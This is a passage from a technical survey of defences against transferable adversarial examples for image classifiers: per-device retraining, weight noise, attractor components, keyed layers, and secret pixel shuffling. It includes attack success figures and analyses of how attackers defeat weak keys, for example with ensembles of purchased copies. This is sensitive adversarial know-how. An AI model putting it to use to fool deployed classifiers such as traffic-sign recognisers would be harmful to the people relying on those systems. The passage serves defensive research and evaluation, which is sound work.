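Two copies can have very different weights and still produce identical outputs. Suppose a layer has 256 units. If the manufacturer shuffles their order and rearranges the next layer's weights to match, almost every weight in both layers changes, but the network's output is the same for every input. The units can be ordered in about $10^{507}$ ways, and noise that fools one of the resulting copies would fool all the others.

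The copies have to compute different functions, especially with different decision boundaries (where the answer changes from one class to another) near the images an attacker would alter. Retraining may not achieve this. In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) point out that a linear support vector machine, which draws a straight boundary midway between two classes, ends up the same regardless of its initial weights or the order of its training data. They expect neural networks retrained on the same data to end up similar too.

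Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, instead measure the variety among networks by how widely their weights are spread, and argue that a wide spread means different decision boundaries. In their experiments, networks for traffic signs had less spread than networks for two other datasets, and adversarial noise transferred more often between the traffic-sign networks. But three datasets are limited evidence, and the shuffled copies above would have widely spread weights even though they all compute the same function.

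### Retraining, and adding noise to the weights

Zhang and colleagues trained ten VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, made untargeted noise on each, and tried it on the other nine. They used three attacks that need only the predicted label. Noise from two of them transferred less than 6% of the time, while noise from the third, GeoDA, transferred 27.0% of the time. For networks that recognise German traffic signs, the three rates were between 5.4% and 7.8%.

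These figures probably overstate how much retraining helps. All three attacks, like Katzir and Elovici's, shrink the noise until the image lies only just past the source's boundary, and such weak noise is often specific to one copy. *Sitatapatra* compares two ordinary ResNet-18 networks that differ only in their initial weights. DeepFool, which also looks for the nearest boundary, cut the source's accuracy to 1.0% but left the target's at 88.2%. A single gradient step of about 5 levels out of 255 cut the source's accuracy only to 18.1%, but it cut the target's to 50.2%.

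Adding noise to the weights takes much less computation than retraining. Zhou and colleagues trained one network and added a random number to each weight, with a standard deviation of 0.01. They meant to redraw these numbers at every request, but a manufacturer could also draw them once per device. They tested the method by running a targeted attack on the original network and trying the resulting images on the altered one. The attack has a confidence setting, which controls how far past the decision boundary it pushes the image. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the original network gets about 84% of unaltered images right.

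| Attack confidence | Average size of the noise | Original network | With noise added to its weights | Drawn from ten separately trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.332 | 0.0% | 69.7% | 81.6% |
| 5 | 0.510 | 0.0% | 8.9% | 78.9% |
| 10 | 0.705 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 72.9% |

At the lowest confidence, weight noise seems to protect almost as well as retraining, but nearly all of its protection disappears once the attacker makes the adversarial noise about 50% larger. Weight noise evidently shifts the decision boundary only slightly, much less than separate training does.

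Larger random numbers would shift it further, but they also lower accuracy on ordinary images. *Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) therefore retrains each copy after adding weight noise, using a differently transformed version of the training data for each. Retraining restores the accuracy but gives up much of the saving. The different data should make the copies differ more, since Amich and Eshete expect that copies of one base model would otherwise be fooled by much of the same adversarial noise.

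### Rewriting a copy without retraining

Zhang and colleagues propose a method that needs no further training. Every copy contains the same original network $M$, plus a small component $R_k$ that depends on a secret key $k$. The copy adds the two sets of class scores and rescales the total:

$$M_k(x)=\frac{M(x)+R_k(x)}{\|M(x)+R_k(x)\|_1}$$

In the most effective version, $R_k$ works like a watermark detector. It has a set of random patterns for each class. For each pattern, it multiplies the image's pixels by the pattern's values, adds up the results, and measures how far the total is from the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. The class gets a higher score when these distances are small. A slight change to the image can move a total from one grid point towards the next, so $R_k$ adds steep bumps and holes to the smooth scores of $M$. These act as attractors, because an attack that follows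 the slope ends up in a nearby hole. Each copy has different patterns, so its holes are in different places.

A simpler version has one random pattern per class and no grid. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version with no patterns. It gives each class a randomly chosen partner class and adds 0.8 times the partner's score to the class's own score. An attacker then has to lower both scores, and the partner differs from copy to copy. The table shows how often noise that fooled one CIFAR-10 copy also fooled another.

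| How the copies differ | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained with new seeds | 5.5% | 5.8% | 27.0% |
| Partner classes | 22.7% | 34.0% | 20.5% |
| One random pattern per class | 40.1% | 47.7% | 39.1% |
| Random patterns with a grid | 3.7% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Retrained, plus patterns with a grid | 3.7% | 2.5% | 5.3% |

The copies in the fourth row share every weight of $M$, yet they resist each other's noise better than retrained networks do. Zhang and colleagues also found that the gradients of retrained copies still pointed in fairly similar directions on average, while those of copies with the grid were almost at right angles.

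The partner-class version is weaker than the number of possible copies suggests. Ten classes allow about 3.6 million arrangements, but each class has only ten possible partners, so about one copy in ten will give a particular class the same partner as the attacker's copy does.

All of these versions depend on hiding the weights. $R_k$ is a separate component, so someone who extracts the weights from one device could remove it and optimise noise on $M$, which every copy contains. A follow-up paper, *Adaptive Attractors* (Zhang, Fang and Chang, 2023), models the copies mathematically and assumes that an input in one of $M$'s own weak regions fools every copy. If that's roughly true, stolen weights would let an attacker defeat the defence without learning any other buyer's key.

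### A key built into the network's layers

*Sitatapatra* builds the key into the network before training. After each convolutional layer it adds a guard and a detector. The guard rescales each of the layer's channels using both the image and a constant determined by the key. The detector puts every activation through a polynomial and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. Training penalises the network whenever a clean image sets off the alarm, so that fewer than 1% of them do.

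The two keys in the main experiment are $2x^2+3x+5<6$ and $0.1x^2-x+2<3$. If the activations can't be negative, which is usual after this kind of layer, the first key caps them at about 0.28 and the second at about 10.9. The table gives results for noise made on a ResNet-18 with one key and tested on a ResNet-18 with the other, next to results for the two ordinary networks.

| Attack | Ordinary target's accuracy | Keyed target's accuracy | Share the keyed target detected |
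|---|---|---|---|
| One step, about 5 levels | 50.2% | 59.4% | 1.2% |
| DeepFool, 50 steps | 88.2% | 77.3% | 7.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, much larger noise | 15.0% | 20.6% | 95.5% |

The key does little to stop transfer here. It even seems to make DeepFool's noise more harmful, although that noise was about five times larger than on the ordinary networks. The detector is more useful, since it catches nearly all of the very large noise. But medium-sized noise can get past both the key and the detector. One gradient step of about 13 levels lowered the keyed target's accuracy to 44.7%, and the detector caught it only 0.75% of the time.

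Keys also have to differ enough from one another. On a small network for handwritten digits, noise made with the key $2x^2+4x+5<6$ worked almost equally well on a copy with the key $2x^2+3x+5<6$, though not the other way round. The two keys cap the activations at similar values, about 0.22 and 0.28. There are therefore far fewer useful keys than polynomials. For a mass-market product, *Sitatapatra* suggests perhaps several dozen families of devices, each with its own key.

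#### Tracing an attack to its source

If the key affects the noise, a manufacturer may be able to work out which copy an attacker used. *Sitatapatra* tests this with four keyed networks. A separate classifier was trained on 5,000 adversarial images to identify the key behind each one, then tested on 10,000 new images. It was right 72% of the time when all the noise came from single gradient steps, but only 40% when the images came from a mixture of three attacks, compared with 25% for guessing.

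The classifier recognised distinctive keys more easily. With single-step noise, its predictions of the two most distinctive keys were right 90% of the time, compared with 53% and 56% for the two similar ones. If a family of devices shares a key, though, tracing identifies only the family, so the manufacturer would need a separate key for each device to find the buyer.

### Training each version on hidden patterns

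Ding and colleagues consider an owner whose model leaks repeatedly and who replaces each leaked version with a new one. The attacker has the full weights of every earlier version but not of the current one, and is therefore stronger than the attacker in the replication experiments.

To make a new version, the owner chooses a point in the original network's feature space, well away from the features of real training images, and alters computer-generated images until their features match that point. The owner adds these images to the training data, labeled as the class they want to protect, and trains a new network from scratch. The new network has to extend that class's region to include the altered images, which changes the shape of the boundary in a way that depends on the chosen point.

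The choice of point matters, as Ding and colleagues show with straight boundaries in two dimensions. If two versions have boundaries that tilt in opposite directions, the regions where they make mistakes may not overlap at all, in which case nothing transfers. But every boundary has to separate the same two classes, which limits how different further versions can be. In their example, the upper limit on transfer from all earlier versions is zero with two versions and roughly 0.4 with eight.

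With real networks, they trained 50 candidates and repeatedly picked the one that best resisted a joint attack on the versions already in use. This produced a sequence of eight versions. Targeted noise made on one version fooled another 19% of the time on CIFAR-10, 13% on photographs of skin lesions and 2% on faces. The main CIFAR-10 experiment protected only one of the ten classes, against noise aimed at that class.

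### What each method costs

The experiments on these methods used different networks and graphics processors, so the computing requirements below are only a rough guide. The accuracies are for unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

| Method | Accuracy before and after | Extra cost per copy | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining (Zhang and colleagues) | No expected loss | 3,800 seconds of training | Limited by cost |
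| Noise in the weights (Zhou and colleagues) | 84.0%, 83.3% | Almost none | No fixed limit |
| Patterns with a grid (Zhang and colleagues) | 96.3%, 94.5% | 2 KB, and 0.4 ms on top of 3.5 ms per image | No fixed limit |
| Partner classes (Zhang and colleagues) | 96.3%, 94.0% | Almost none | About 3.6 million for ten classes |
| *Sitatapatra* | Unclear | Separate training, and 0.64% to 7.45% more computation in use | Several dozen suggested |
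| Hidden patterns (Ding and colleagues) | 92.1%, 91.4% | About 12 minutes of training | Eight, chosen from 50 |

*Sitatapatra* lists the same clean accuracies for its ordinary and keyed networks, so its tables can't show how much the key reduces accuracy. Training time for hidden patterns rises to over an hour per version if the owner trains 50 candidates to find eight. Other researchers have trained several networks together and penalised them for sharing noise or having similar gradients, but Zhang and colleagues note that the computation required grows with the square of the number of networks. The examples they cite produced only two and six networks.

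### Attackers who hold several copies

Anyone who can buy one device can usually buy ten. An attacker with several copies can run an ensemble attack on them. In the earlier notation, copy $i$'s gradient is a shared part $s$ plus its own part $u_i$, so the average over $N$ copies is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x L_i = s+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i$$

If the copies' own parts are independent, their average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, while $s$ stays the same size. Suppose each copy's own part is three times as large as the shared part. For noise of a fixed length, following one copy's gradient then achieves about 32% of the greatest possible effect on unseen copies. Averaging the gradients of nine copies raises this to 71%, and averaging 36 raises it to 89%. If the manufacturer makes each copy's own part ten times as large as the shared part, the attacker needs 100 copies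 to reach 71%. Making copies more different therefore increases the number of copies an attacker needs, but doesn't rule out an attack.

Zhang and colleagues ran a version of this test. They averaged the outputs of several copies, ran DeepFool on the average with full access to the weights, and kept only the noise that fooled all of those copies. The success rate on a new copy rose with the number of copies averaged. Networks with both new seeds and attractors still did better than networks with new seeds alone.

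The follow-up paper examined why. When an attack on one copy succeeded, nearly all of the change in the original class's score came from either the shared network or the attractors, and seldom from both. When the attacker used eight copies, the attractors contributed less. The success rate rose roughly linearly with the number of copies the attacker used.

*Adaptive Attractors* therefore varies the strength of $R_k$ with the image's distance from the boundary, making it strongest both close to the boundary and far from it. The strength then changes as an attack moves the image step by step. With this change, the attack's success rate levelled off at around 15%, even when the attacker held many copies. However, Zhang and colleagues had designed this attack for the older defence, so one that allows for the changing strength might do better. An attacker who can separate the shared network from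 the attractors can also still use it.

Zhou and colleagues attacked ten separately trained networks jointly, then tested the noise on another ten from the same pool, which classified inputs by majority vote. The second group resisted noise that only just fooled the first, but resisted less well as the attack's confidence rose. Zhou and colleagues argue that an owner who can keep training new networks needn't worry about joint attacks, provided the networks' decision boundaries differ enough. But new networks trained by the same process still share $s$.

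Ding and colleagues give the clearest figures. The table shows how often a joint attack on all the earlier versions of the CIFAR-10 model fooled the next one.

| Version under attack | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise that fools at least one earlier version | 7% | 26% | 35% | 51% | 61% | 71% | 75% |
| Noise that fools every earlier version | 7% | 27% | 36% | 54% | 66% | 77% | 84% |

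These are targeted attacks, which usually transfer less well than untargeted ones. Choosing the hidden patterns at random gave much weaker protection, with attacks succeeding more than 90% of the time against every version after the second. Choosing them carefully therefore delays an attacker, but one with seven versions still succeeds against the eighth 75% of the time. Adding a filter that looks for noise made on earlier versions lowered that rate to 22.5%.

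*Sitatapatra* tests only one source at a time, so its resistance to joint attacks is unknown. Its proposal for several dozen families is also vulnerable to an attacker who buys several devices. If there were 36 equally common families, an attacker with devices from eight of them would have a 22% chance of owning an exact copy of a random victim's network, in which case the noise would not need to transfer between keys.

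## Secret transformations of the input

A manufacturer can give each copy different parameters by training it on differently transformed images, rather than by changing the parameters directly. For each copy, it draws a random key $k$, which determines a transformation $g_k$, applies $g_k$ to every training image, and trains the network on the results. The finished device applies the same $g_k$ to every image before the network classifies it.

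Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy proposed a simple version in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*. It shuffles all the pixels of an image into a fixed order set by a secret key, and each self-driving car, for example, would have its own key. The transformation must not depend on the training data, because an attacker with the same data could then learn it. They also assume the attacker never sees the shuffled image, since comparing it with the original would reveal the key. If the attacker owns the device, hiding the key and the shuffled image requires protected hardware, because both pass through the device's memory.

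They tried the shuffle on small convolutional networks and seem to have made the noise on an ordinary network of the same design. On handwritten digits, the key raised the error rate on clean images from 1% to 3%. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest noise that causes an error, made the ordinary network misclassify nearly every image, but the keyed network misclassified only 9% to 15%. A single gradient step did more damage, raising the keyed network's error rate on pictures of clothing from 11.2% to 27.5%, while the Carlini–Wagner attack never raised it above 13.5%. So noise that only just fools the network it was made on is a weak test of a key, as it was of retraining.

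The transformation can be something other than a shuffle. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) applies a modified form of AES, a standard cipher, to the bytes of files. But a shuffle is the easiest kind to analyse, and the analysis shows how a key can appear to work when it has no effect.

### A shuffle that protects nothing

Suppose a linear classifier has 100 inputs, fifty with a weight of +1 and fifty with a weight of −1. As in the earlier example, a clean image scores 5 and the attacker can shift each input by 0.1. The manufacturer shuffles the inputs with a secret permutation $P$ and trains on the shuffled images. Training sees the same data in a different order, so it learns the same weights in that order, $Pw$ instead of $w$. The device's score for an image $x$ is then

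$$(Pw)\cdot(Px)=w\cdot x$$

which is exactly the score that an unkeyed classifier would give. The composite function is the same for every key.

Suppose someone tests this defence by stealing the weights $Pw$ and feeding them raw images. Without the key, the tester assumes that the first weight belongs to the first input, and so on, and shifts each input against the sign of its assumed weight. About half of these shifts lower the device's score and half raise it. The total change averages 0 and is typically about 1 in either direction, so a score of 5 almost never becomes negative. Guessing the key is infeasible because there are about $10^{158}$ orderings. Averaging the gradient over many guessed keys doesn't help either, because each input gets a weight of +1 as often as −1, which makes the average zero for every input.

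An attacker can still fool the device without the key or the stolen weights. Anyone who trains an ordinary classifier on unshuffled images gets $w$, and noise made on that copy changes the device's score by −10, from 5 to −5. A tester who makes noise only on the stolen weights would miss this attack and wrongly conclude that the defence works perfectly. If the weights all had different sizes, the attacker could also recover the key by matching the stolen weights to those of the ordinary copy.

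At least one real scheme uses permutations that cancel in this way, but to hinder attackers who target a model's parameters. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) reorders and rescales a network's internal channels according to a key while exactly preserving its outputs. Like the reordering of units described earlier, this does nothing to stop noise in the input from transferring.

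A fully connected network, in which each first-layer unit has a weight for every pixel, is nearly as easy to analyse. If $W$ holds the first-layer weights of the keyed network, then

$$W(Px)=(WP)x$$

so the keyed network acts like an unkeyed one whose first-layer weights are $WP$. Each step of ordinary gradient descent preserves this match. Training starts from independent random weights, and reordering them gives another start that was just as likely. The keyed network is therefore one that the manufacturer could have got by training without a key from a different random seed.

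So such a key protects no better than retraining does, and an attacker can prepare for it by training copies of the model without a key.

### Why convolutional networks differ

The first layer of a convolutional network usually applies small filters, perhaps 3 by 3 pixels, with the same weights at every position in the image. This builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related and that an edge looks much the same wherever it appears. After the whole image is shuffled, the nine pixels under a filter come from unrelated places, which differ at each position, so no filter can undo the shuffle by reordering its weights. The network has to learn a different function, and noise computed on a copy without the shuffle may no longer fool it.

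The network also learns less well. *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues, 2019) found that shuffling whole images raised the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 21% to 47%. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya) reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.45% to 65.16% with a better network, and that accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73.70% to 9.99%.

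So convolutional networks lose accuracy because they can't compensate for the shuffle, and any protection beyond that of a new seed comes from the same inability. A manufacturer would like a transformation that disrupts the attacker's gradients without destroying the patterns the network needs.

### Block-wise pixel shuffling

AprilPyone and Kiya shuffle values only within small blocks. They divide the image into blocks of, say, 4 by 4 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each block becomes a list of 48 numbers. The key seeds a random number generator, which produces one ordering of the 48 positions, and the method rearranges every list in that order. A red value can end up as the blue value of another pixel. The method then turns each list back into a block and returns it to its original place. The network trains on the resulting images, and the device applies the same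 procedure to every image it receives.

The image keeps its block-level layout, so the network keeps most of its accuracy if the blocks are small. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attacker has the weights but guesses the wrong key, then runs PGD with a limit of 8 levels on the network with that key's transformation applied to its input. The success rate is measured on 1,000 images that the network classifies correctly with the right key.

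| Block size | Possible orderings | Clean accuracy | PGD success with a guessed key |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | – | 95.45% | 100% |
| 2 by 2 | 479 million | 94.45% | 9.80% |
| 4 by 4 | about $10^{61}$ | 91.84% | 3.30% |
| 8 by 8 | about $10^{356}$ | 85.12% | 4.00% |
| 16 by 16 | about $10^{1884}$ | 76.22% | 3.42% |

With 4-by-4 blocks there are $48!$ orderings, far too many to try, but an attacker may not need the exact key, as the linear classifier showed. Every shuffle also leaves some properties of the image unchanged, such as the average of each block's 48 values, so noise that brightens or darkens whole blocks reaches the network intact.

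A second transformation from the same paper, bit flipping, shows that the number of keys can be a misleading measure of security. It inverts the values at half of the positions in a block, selected by the key, so that dark becomes bright. When the block size increased from 4-by-4 to 16-by-16, the number of keys rose from about $3\times10^{13}$ to more than $10^{229}$, but the success rate of PGD with a guessed key also rose, from 4.64% to 98.98%.

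A third transformation uses a cipher-based lookup table to replace the values at half of the positions. With 4-by-4 blocks, accuracy was 92.30% on clean inputs and 91.48% under PGD.

#### The designers' adaptive attacks

AprilPyone and Kiya also designed attacks specifically for their defence. In one, the attacker starts from a random key and repeatedly swaps two of its positions, keeping each swap that improves the stolen network's accuracy on a batch of images. Noise made with the resulting key succeeded 77.76% of the time against bit flipping but only 3.70% of the time against shuffling. Averaging gradients over 30 guessed keys succeeded 1.70% of the time, and noise made on a substitute model trained with the attacker's own key succeeded 5.07% of the time.

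The worthless linear classifier would also have passed several of these tests, because attacks that guess keys or average over them fail against it just as badly. The substitute model is the informative test, because a linear classifier trained with another key computes the same function, so noise made on it would have transferred perfectly. Block-wise shuffling passed this test, which is evidence that networks with different keys have different weaknesses. However, the attacker used PGD without any of the methods that improve transfer.

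Some of the other results show less than their labels suggest. The Carlini–Wagner attack and a related attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time against shuffling, but their settings pushed images only just past the boundary of the wrong function. In the paper's query attacks, the attacker queries the model with the attacker's own key, so the results don't show what happens when someone queries a real device that applies the correct key.

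### Other ways to use a key

Taran and colleagues spread the secret over several branches, each with its own key and classifier, and add up the classifiers' outputs. When each branch shuffled the whole image, a system with 25 branches still had an error rate of 39% on clean CIFAR-10 images, so Taran and colleagues applied the keys to the image's frequencies instead. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad and smooth to fine and sharp. Each branch flips the signs of some waves within one band of frequencies, then turns the result back into an image. The picture stays recognisable, partly because no branch changes the lowest frequencies, but noise in those frequencies would also reach every classifier unchanged.

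*A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Iijima, Shiota and Kiya, 2024) uses four vision transformers as the branches, each trained with its own block-shuffling key. The simple version averages all four outputs. Another version averages a random selection of three or four outputs for each image.

*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian et al., 2022) introduces LINAC, which encodes each image with a small neural network. For every image, the device trains a new network to predict each pixel's colour from its coordinates. A 64-bit key determines the network's starting weights and the order in which it trains on the pixels. After ten passes over the image, the device stops training and records the activations of one hidden layer at each pixel. The classifier receives these activations instead of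 the colours. Encoding an image this way takes about as much computation as running a very large image classifier on it.

Other designs keep their choice of features secret instead of altering the image. Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018), in *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, built detectors of edited photographs that use a random subset of the features. An attacker who doesn't know the subset has to attack a detector that uses all of them. *Effectiveness of random deep feature selection for securing image manipulation detectors* (2019) applies the idea to the internal features of a convolutional network, where a key fixes the selection for both training and use. Nowroozi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Resisting Deep Learning Models Against Adversarial Attack Transferability via Feature Randomization*, applied it to malicious network traffic.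 They took 1,728 features from a trained network, chose some at random, and trained a support vector machine on those.

Finally, a manufacturer can hide part of the network along with the key. Vision transformers and some convolutional networks begin by cutting the image into square patches, and a first layer called the patch embedding turns each patch into a list of numbers. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) shuffled the values inside each patch and retrained only the patch embedding and the final layer of a public network, using one pass through ImageNet. They assume the attacker doesn't have the weights of either retrained layer, which is a milder threat than theft of the whole model.

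The table gives the designers' own results. AutoAttack is a standard suite of three gradient attacks and one query attack, called Square.

| Scheme and data | Clean accuracy without and with the secret | Accuracy under attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 keyed branches, CIFAR-10 | 79.0%, 80.8% | 76.7% to 79.1% | Three forms of Carlini–Wagner |
| Four keyed transformers, CIFAR-10 | 99.0%, 98.3% | 1.5% | AutoAttack, 8 levels |
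| The same with random selection | 99.0%, 98.2% | 76.3% | AutoAttack, 8 levels |
| LINAC, CIFAR-10 | about 97%, 93.1% | 37.0% | Four attacks on 23 source models, 8 levels |
| 30 secret features, network traffic | 96.0%, 96.0% | 63.6% to 74.0% | Eight kinds of attack on the original network |
| Secret patch embedding, ImageNet | 80.2%, 72.0% | 64.7% | AutoAttack on the public network, 4 levels |

These figures depend at least as much on the attack as on the defence. The three gradient attacks in AutoAttack left the simple ensemble of transformers at 98.2% to 98.3% accuracy, no worse than on clean images. Square, which uses only the ensemble's outputs, cut accuracy to 1.5% with the correct keys in place. So harmful noise within 8 levels existed for nearly every image, and the keys had only stopped the gradient attacks from finding it. The high accuracy of the keyed branches may be equally weak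 evidence of robustness, because Taran and colleagues tested them only with Carlini–Wagner noise and left gradient-free attacks for later work.

Rusu and colleagues tested their own defence much harder. They tried 100,000 random keys, and the best gave only 57% accuracy on clean images. They then generated adversarial noise using several kinds of source model, with four attacks on each. They counted an image as correct only if the LINAC classifier labelled it correctly under all four attacks.

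| Source models | LINAC accuracy, noise of 8 levels |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.9% |
| Ten LINAC networks with other keys | 75.6% |
| Ten networks trained on LINAC's approximate reconstruction of the image | 51.2% |
| Network hardened against noise of limited overall length | 39.2% |

Imitating the defence with other keys was one of the least effective approaches. The attacker did far better with a hardened network unrelated to LINAC. This fits the finding by Springer and colleagues that slightly hardened source models produce the most transferable noise, and suggests the LINAC classifier still relies on many of the same patterns as other networks. LINAC has far fewer keys than 4-by-4 shuffling (about $2\times10^{19}$), but it held up better against an attack by Rusu and colleagues that bypasses the keyed step.

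Nowroozi and colleagues tested secret features in two ways. In one test, the support vector machine receives different features from those it was trained on, which wouldn't happen in a real detector. The table above uses the other test, in which it receives the features it was trained on. The attacker in that test is supposed to know which features the detector uses, but the noise was generated from the original network without using that knowledge. The altered samples were all malicious and the detector has only two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%. With a deeper network and 30 features, accuracy ranged from 41% to 80%, depending on the attack.

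Five features out of 1,728 were enough for a clean accuracy of 95%, so the features must be highly redundant. Using a secret random subset therefore loses little accuracy, but noise that shifts most of the features in a harmful direction will also shift most of the subset.

### One key for each device

*Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) presents a version for phones and cars in which every device has its own key. Training a large network from scratch for every key would be impractical, so the method fine-tunes a public vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on shuffled ImageNet photographs.

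The tests used AutoAttack, with a limit of 4 levels, to generate noise from either the public network or a network that the attacker had fine-tuned with a guessed key, which is much like a second device. They also covered LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources by freezing the original weights and training a small number of additional ones.

| Fine-tuning | Block size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise from the public network | Accuracy with noise from a network with another key |
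|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no key | – | 85.10% | 0.0% | – |
| Full | 4 by 4 | 83.40% | 78.76% | 81.45% |
| Full | 8 by 8 | 82.62% | 78.84% | 80.68% |
| Full | 16 by 16 | 82.02% | 78.69% | 79.58% |
| LoRA | 4 by 4 | 81.12% | 78.44% | 51.56% |
| LoRA | 8 by 8 | 79.94% | 78.69% | 7.62% |
| LoRA | 16 by 16 | 79.71% | 78.96% | 0.73% |

With full fine-tuning, noise made for another key lowered accuracy by only about 2 to 3 points. This is the most direct support for per-device keys among the designers' tests, because it uses large photographs, a modern network and the threat a manufacturer would face. But AutoAttack is designed to attack a model directly, and it lacks the random input transformations and ensembles of source models that improve transfer. An attacker who owned several devices could use both. The tests of secret patch embeddings give a hint of what that might achieve. Against a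 version that chose among five keys at random, the attack's success rate rose from 8.5% with one guessed key to 14.8% with five.

#### What each key costs

Full fine-tuning took about 900 minutes on four Nvidia A100 graphics cards, or 60 card-hours per key. Giving each of a thousand devices its own key would take 60,000 card-hours, and doing so for a million would take a single card almost 7,000 years. A manufacturer could afford a key for each customer of an expensive industrial system, or each batch of a cheaper product, but hardly for every phone.

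LoRA took about 1,200 minutes on one card, a third of the computation, and trained only 1.38 million weights instead of 86.57 million. But it isn't a usable shortcut, because with 16-by-16 blocks, noise made with one key cut accuracy to 0.73% on a network with another key (last column of the table). MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that the patch embedding, when tuned with LoRA, doesn't fully capture the shuffle. This is plausible, because their LoRA setting can change that layer in only 16 independent directions, far too few to reorder the 768 values in a patch. Networks with different keys may then process shuffled images in much the same way.

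A tester who used only the public network would have missed this failure, because noise from that network did almost no damage. With the linear classifier the reverse was true, and only an unshuffled source or one with its own key would have revealed the problem. A convincing test therefore needs both plain and keyed source models.

#### When the first layer can undo the shuffle

Vision transformers lose much less accuracy to the shuffle than the convolutional network did. With 16-by-16 blocks, ViT-B/16 lost about 3 points on ImageNet, while the ResNet-18 lost 19 on CIFAR-10. The difference is partly due to architecture and partly to image size, since a block covers a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image but only a small part of an ImageNet photograph.

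ViT-B/16 cuts each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and its first layer is a linear function of the 768 values in a patch. A shuffle within blocks of 4, 8 or 16 pixels keeps every value in its patch and rearranges every patch the same way. Reordering the first layer's weights therefore undoes the shuffle exactly, as it did for the linear classifier. The public network would then keep its full accuracy of 85.10% under any key, without training. But the shuffle would give no protection, because noise made on the public network would fool every device.

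Full fine-tuning evidently did not reach the unprotected solution, because accuracy stayed a little lower and noise from the public network did little harm. But nothing in the training objective rules out that solution, which is more accurate. The same holds for the secret patch embeddings, where the patches and the blocks are both 7 by 7 pixels. The retrained network could have matched the public network's accuracy of 80.15% under any key, but it reached only 71.98%. If a key doesn't reduce accuracy, the network may simply have learned to undo it.

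#### Transfer between keys

*On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models* (2022) measures how often adversarial noise transfers between ResNet-18 networks trained with 4-by-4 shuffling. When the source and target networks shared a key, four attacks succeeded between 99.81% and 100% of the time. With different keys, three of the attacks succeeded between 15.28% and 25.84% of the time, and the fourth succeeded 0.27% of the time. The three higher rates are about three to five times the 5.07% that AprilPyone and Kiya found with PGD for the same type of network and block size, although the settings may have differed in other ways.

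None of these designers' tests isolates the effect of the key, because none compares two networks trained with the same key and different seeds. Attacks transfer much less between different keys than with the same key, but the 100% success rate with the same key suggests that the source was the target network itself. A network with a different key has also been trained separately, which reduces transfer even without a key. Katzir and Elovici, and Zhang and colleagues, found rates from about 5% to 36% between retrained copies without keys, and the rates between different keys fall mostly within that range.

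## A fixed secret compared with fresh randomness

A keyed device applies the same secret transformation to every input, while some other defences draw a new one for each prediction from a distribution that may be public. These random defences have no key to steal, since not even their owner can predict the next draw. Their attacker is still in much the same position as someone who has a keyed device's weights but not its key, because both know how the transformation is chosen but not which one the target will apply. Researchers have attacked random transformations much more thoroughly than keyed ones, so the results are a useful guide to how well keyed ones might work.

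### Random resizing, padding and patching

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) puts two random steps in front of an ordinary ImageNet network. The first resizes a 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 by 330 pixels. The second places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame and fills the rest with zeros. Together, the steps can produce 12,528 different results. The network needs no retraining, and its accuracy on clean images fell by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points.

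They reasoned that noise made in many steps overfits its source, so shifting the image slightly might be enough to break it. The table gives Inception-v3's accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. For the last column, they allowed only four padding positions, one pixel apart, made the noise on three of them and tested it on the fourth.

| Attack | Noise made without resizing or padding, tested with random patterns | Noise made on 21 patterns, tested with random patterns | Noise made on three padding positions, tested on the fourth |
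|---|---|---|---|
| One step, 10 levels | 52.4% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 81.3% | 97.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.9% | 62.9% | 70.2% |

DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner noise fooled the network about 99% of the time at the three source positions but mostly failed one pixel away, even though the network's weights were the same. Both attacks produce minimal noise, which again proved fragile. The larger single-step noise lost almost none of its effect one pixel away, since accuracy at the source positions was already 34.5%. Combined with a hardened network, the defence came second out of 107 entries in a 2017 competition.

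*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tests five transformations. The three simple ones are cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colour levels, and JPEG compression. The other two rebuild the image. Total variance minimisation keeps a random half of the pixels and fills in the rest as smoothly as it can. Image quilting replaces each small patch with one picked at random from the ten most similar in a store of a million patches of clean photographs.

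Guo and colleagues reported that their best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks by someone with the network's weights and 90% of attacks by someone without them. They thought randomness was especially important. But their attacker with the weights didn't know the defence existed, and was therefore much weaker than one who knows the algorithm and lacks only the random draw.

### Averaging over the draws

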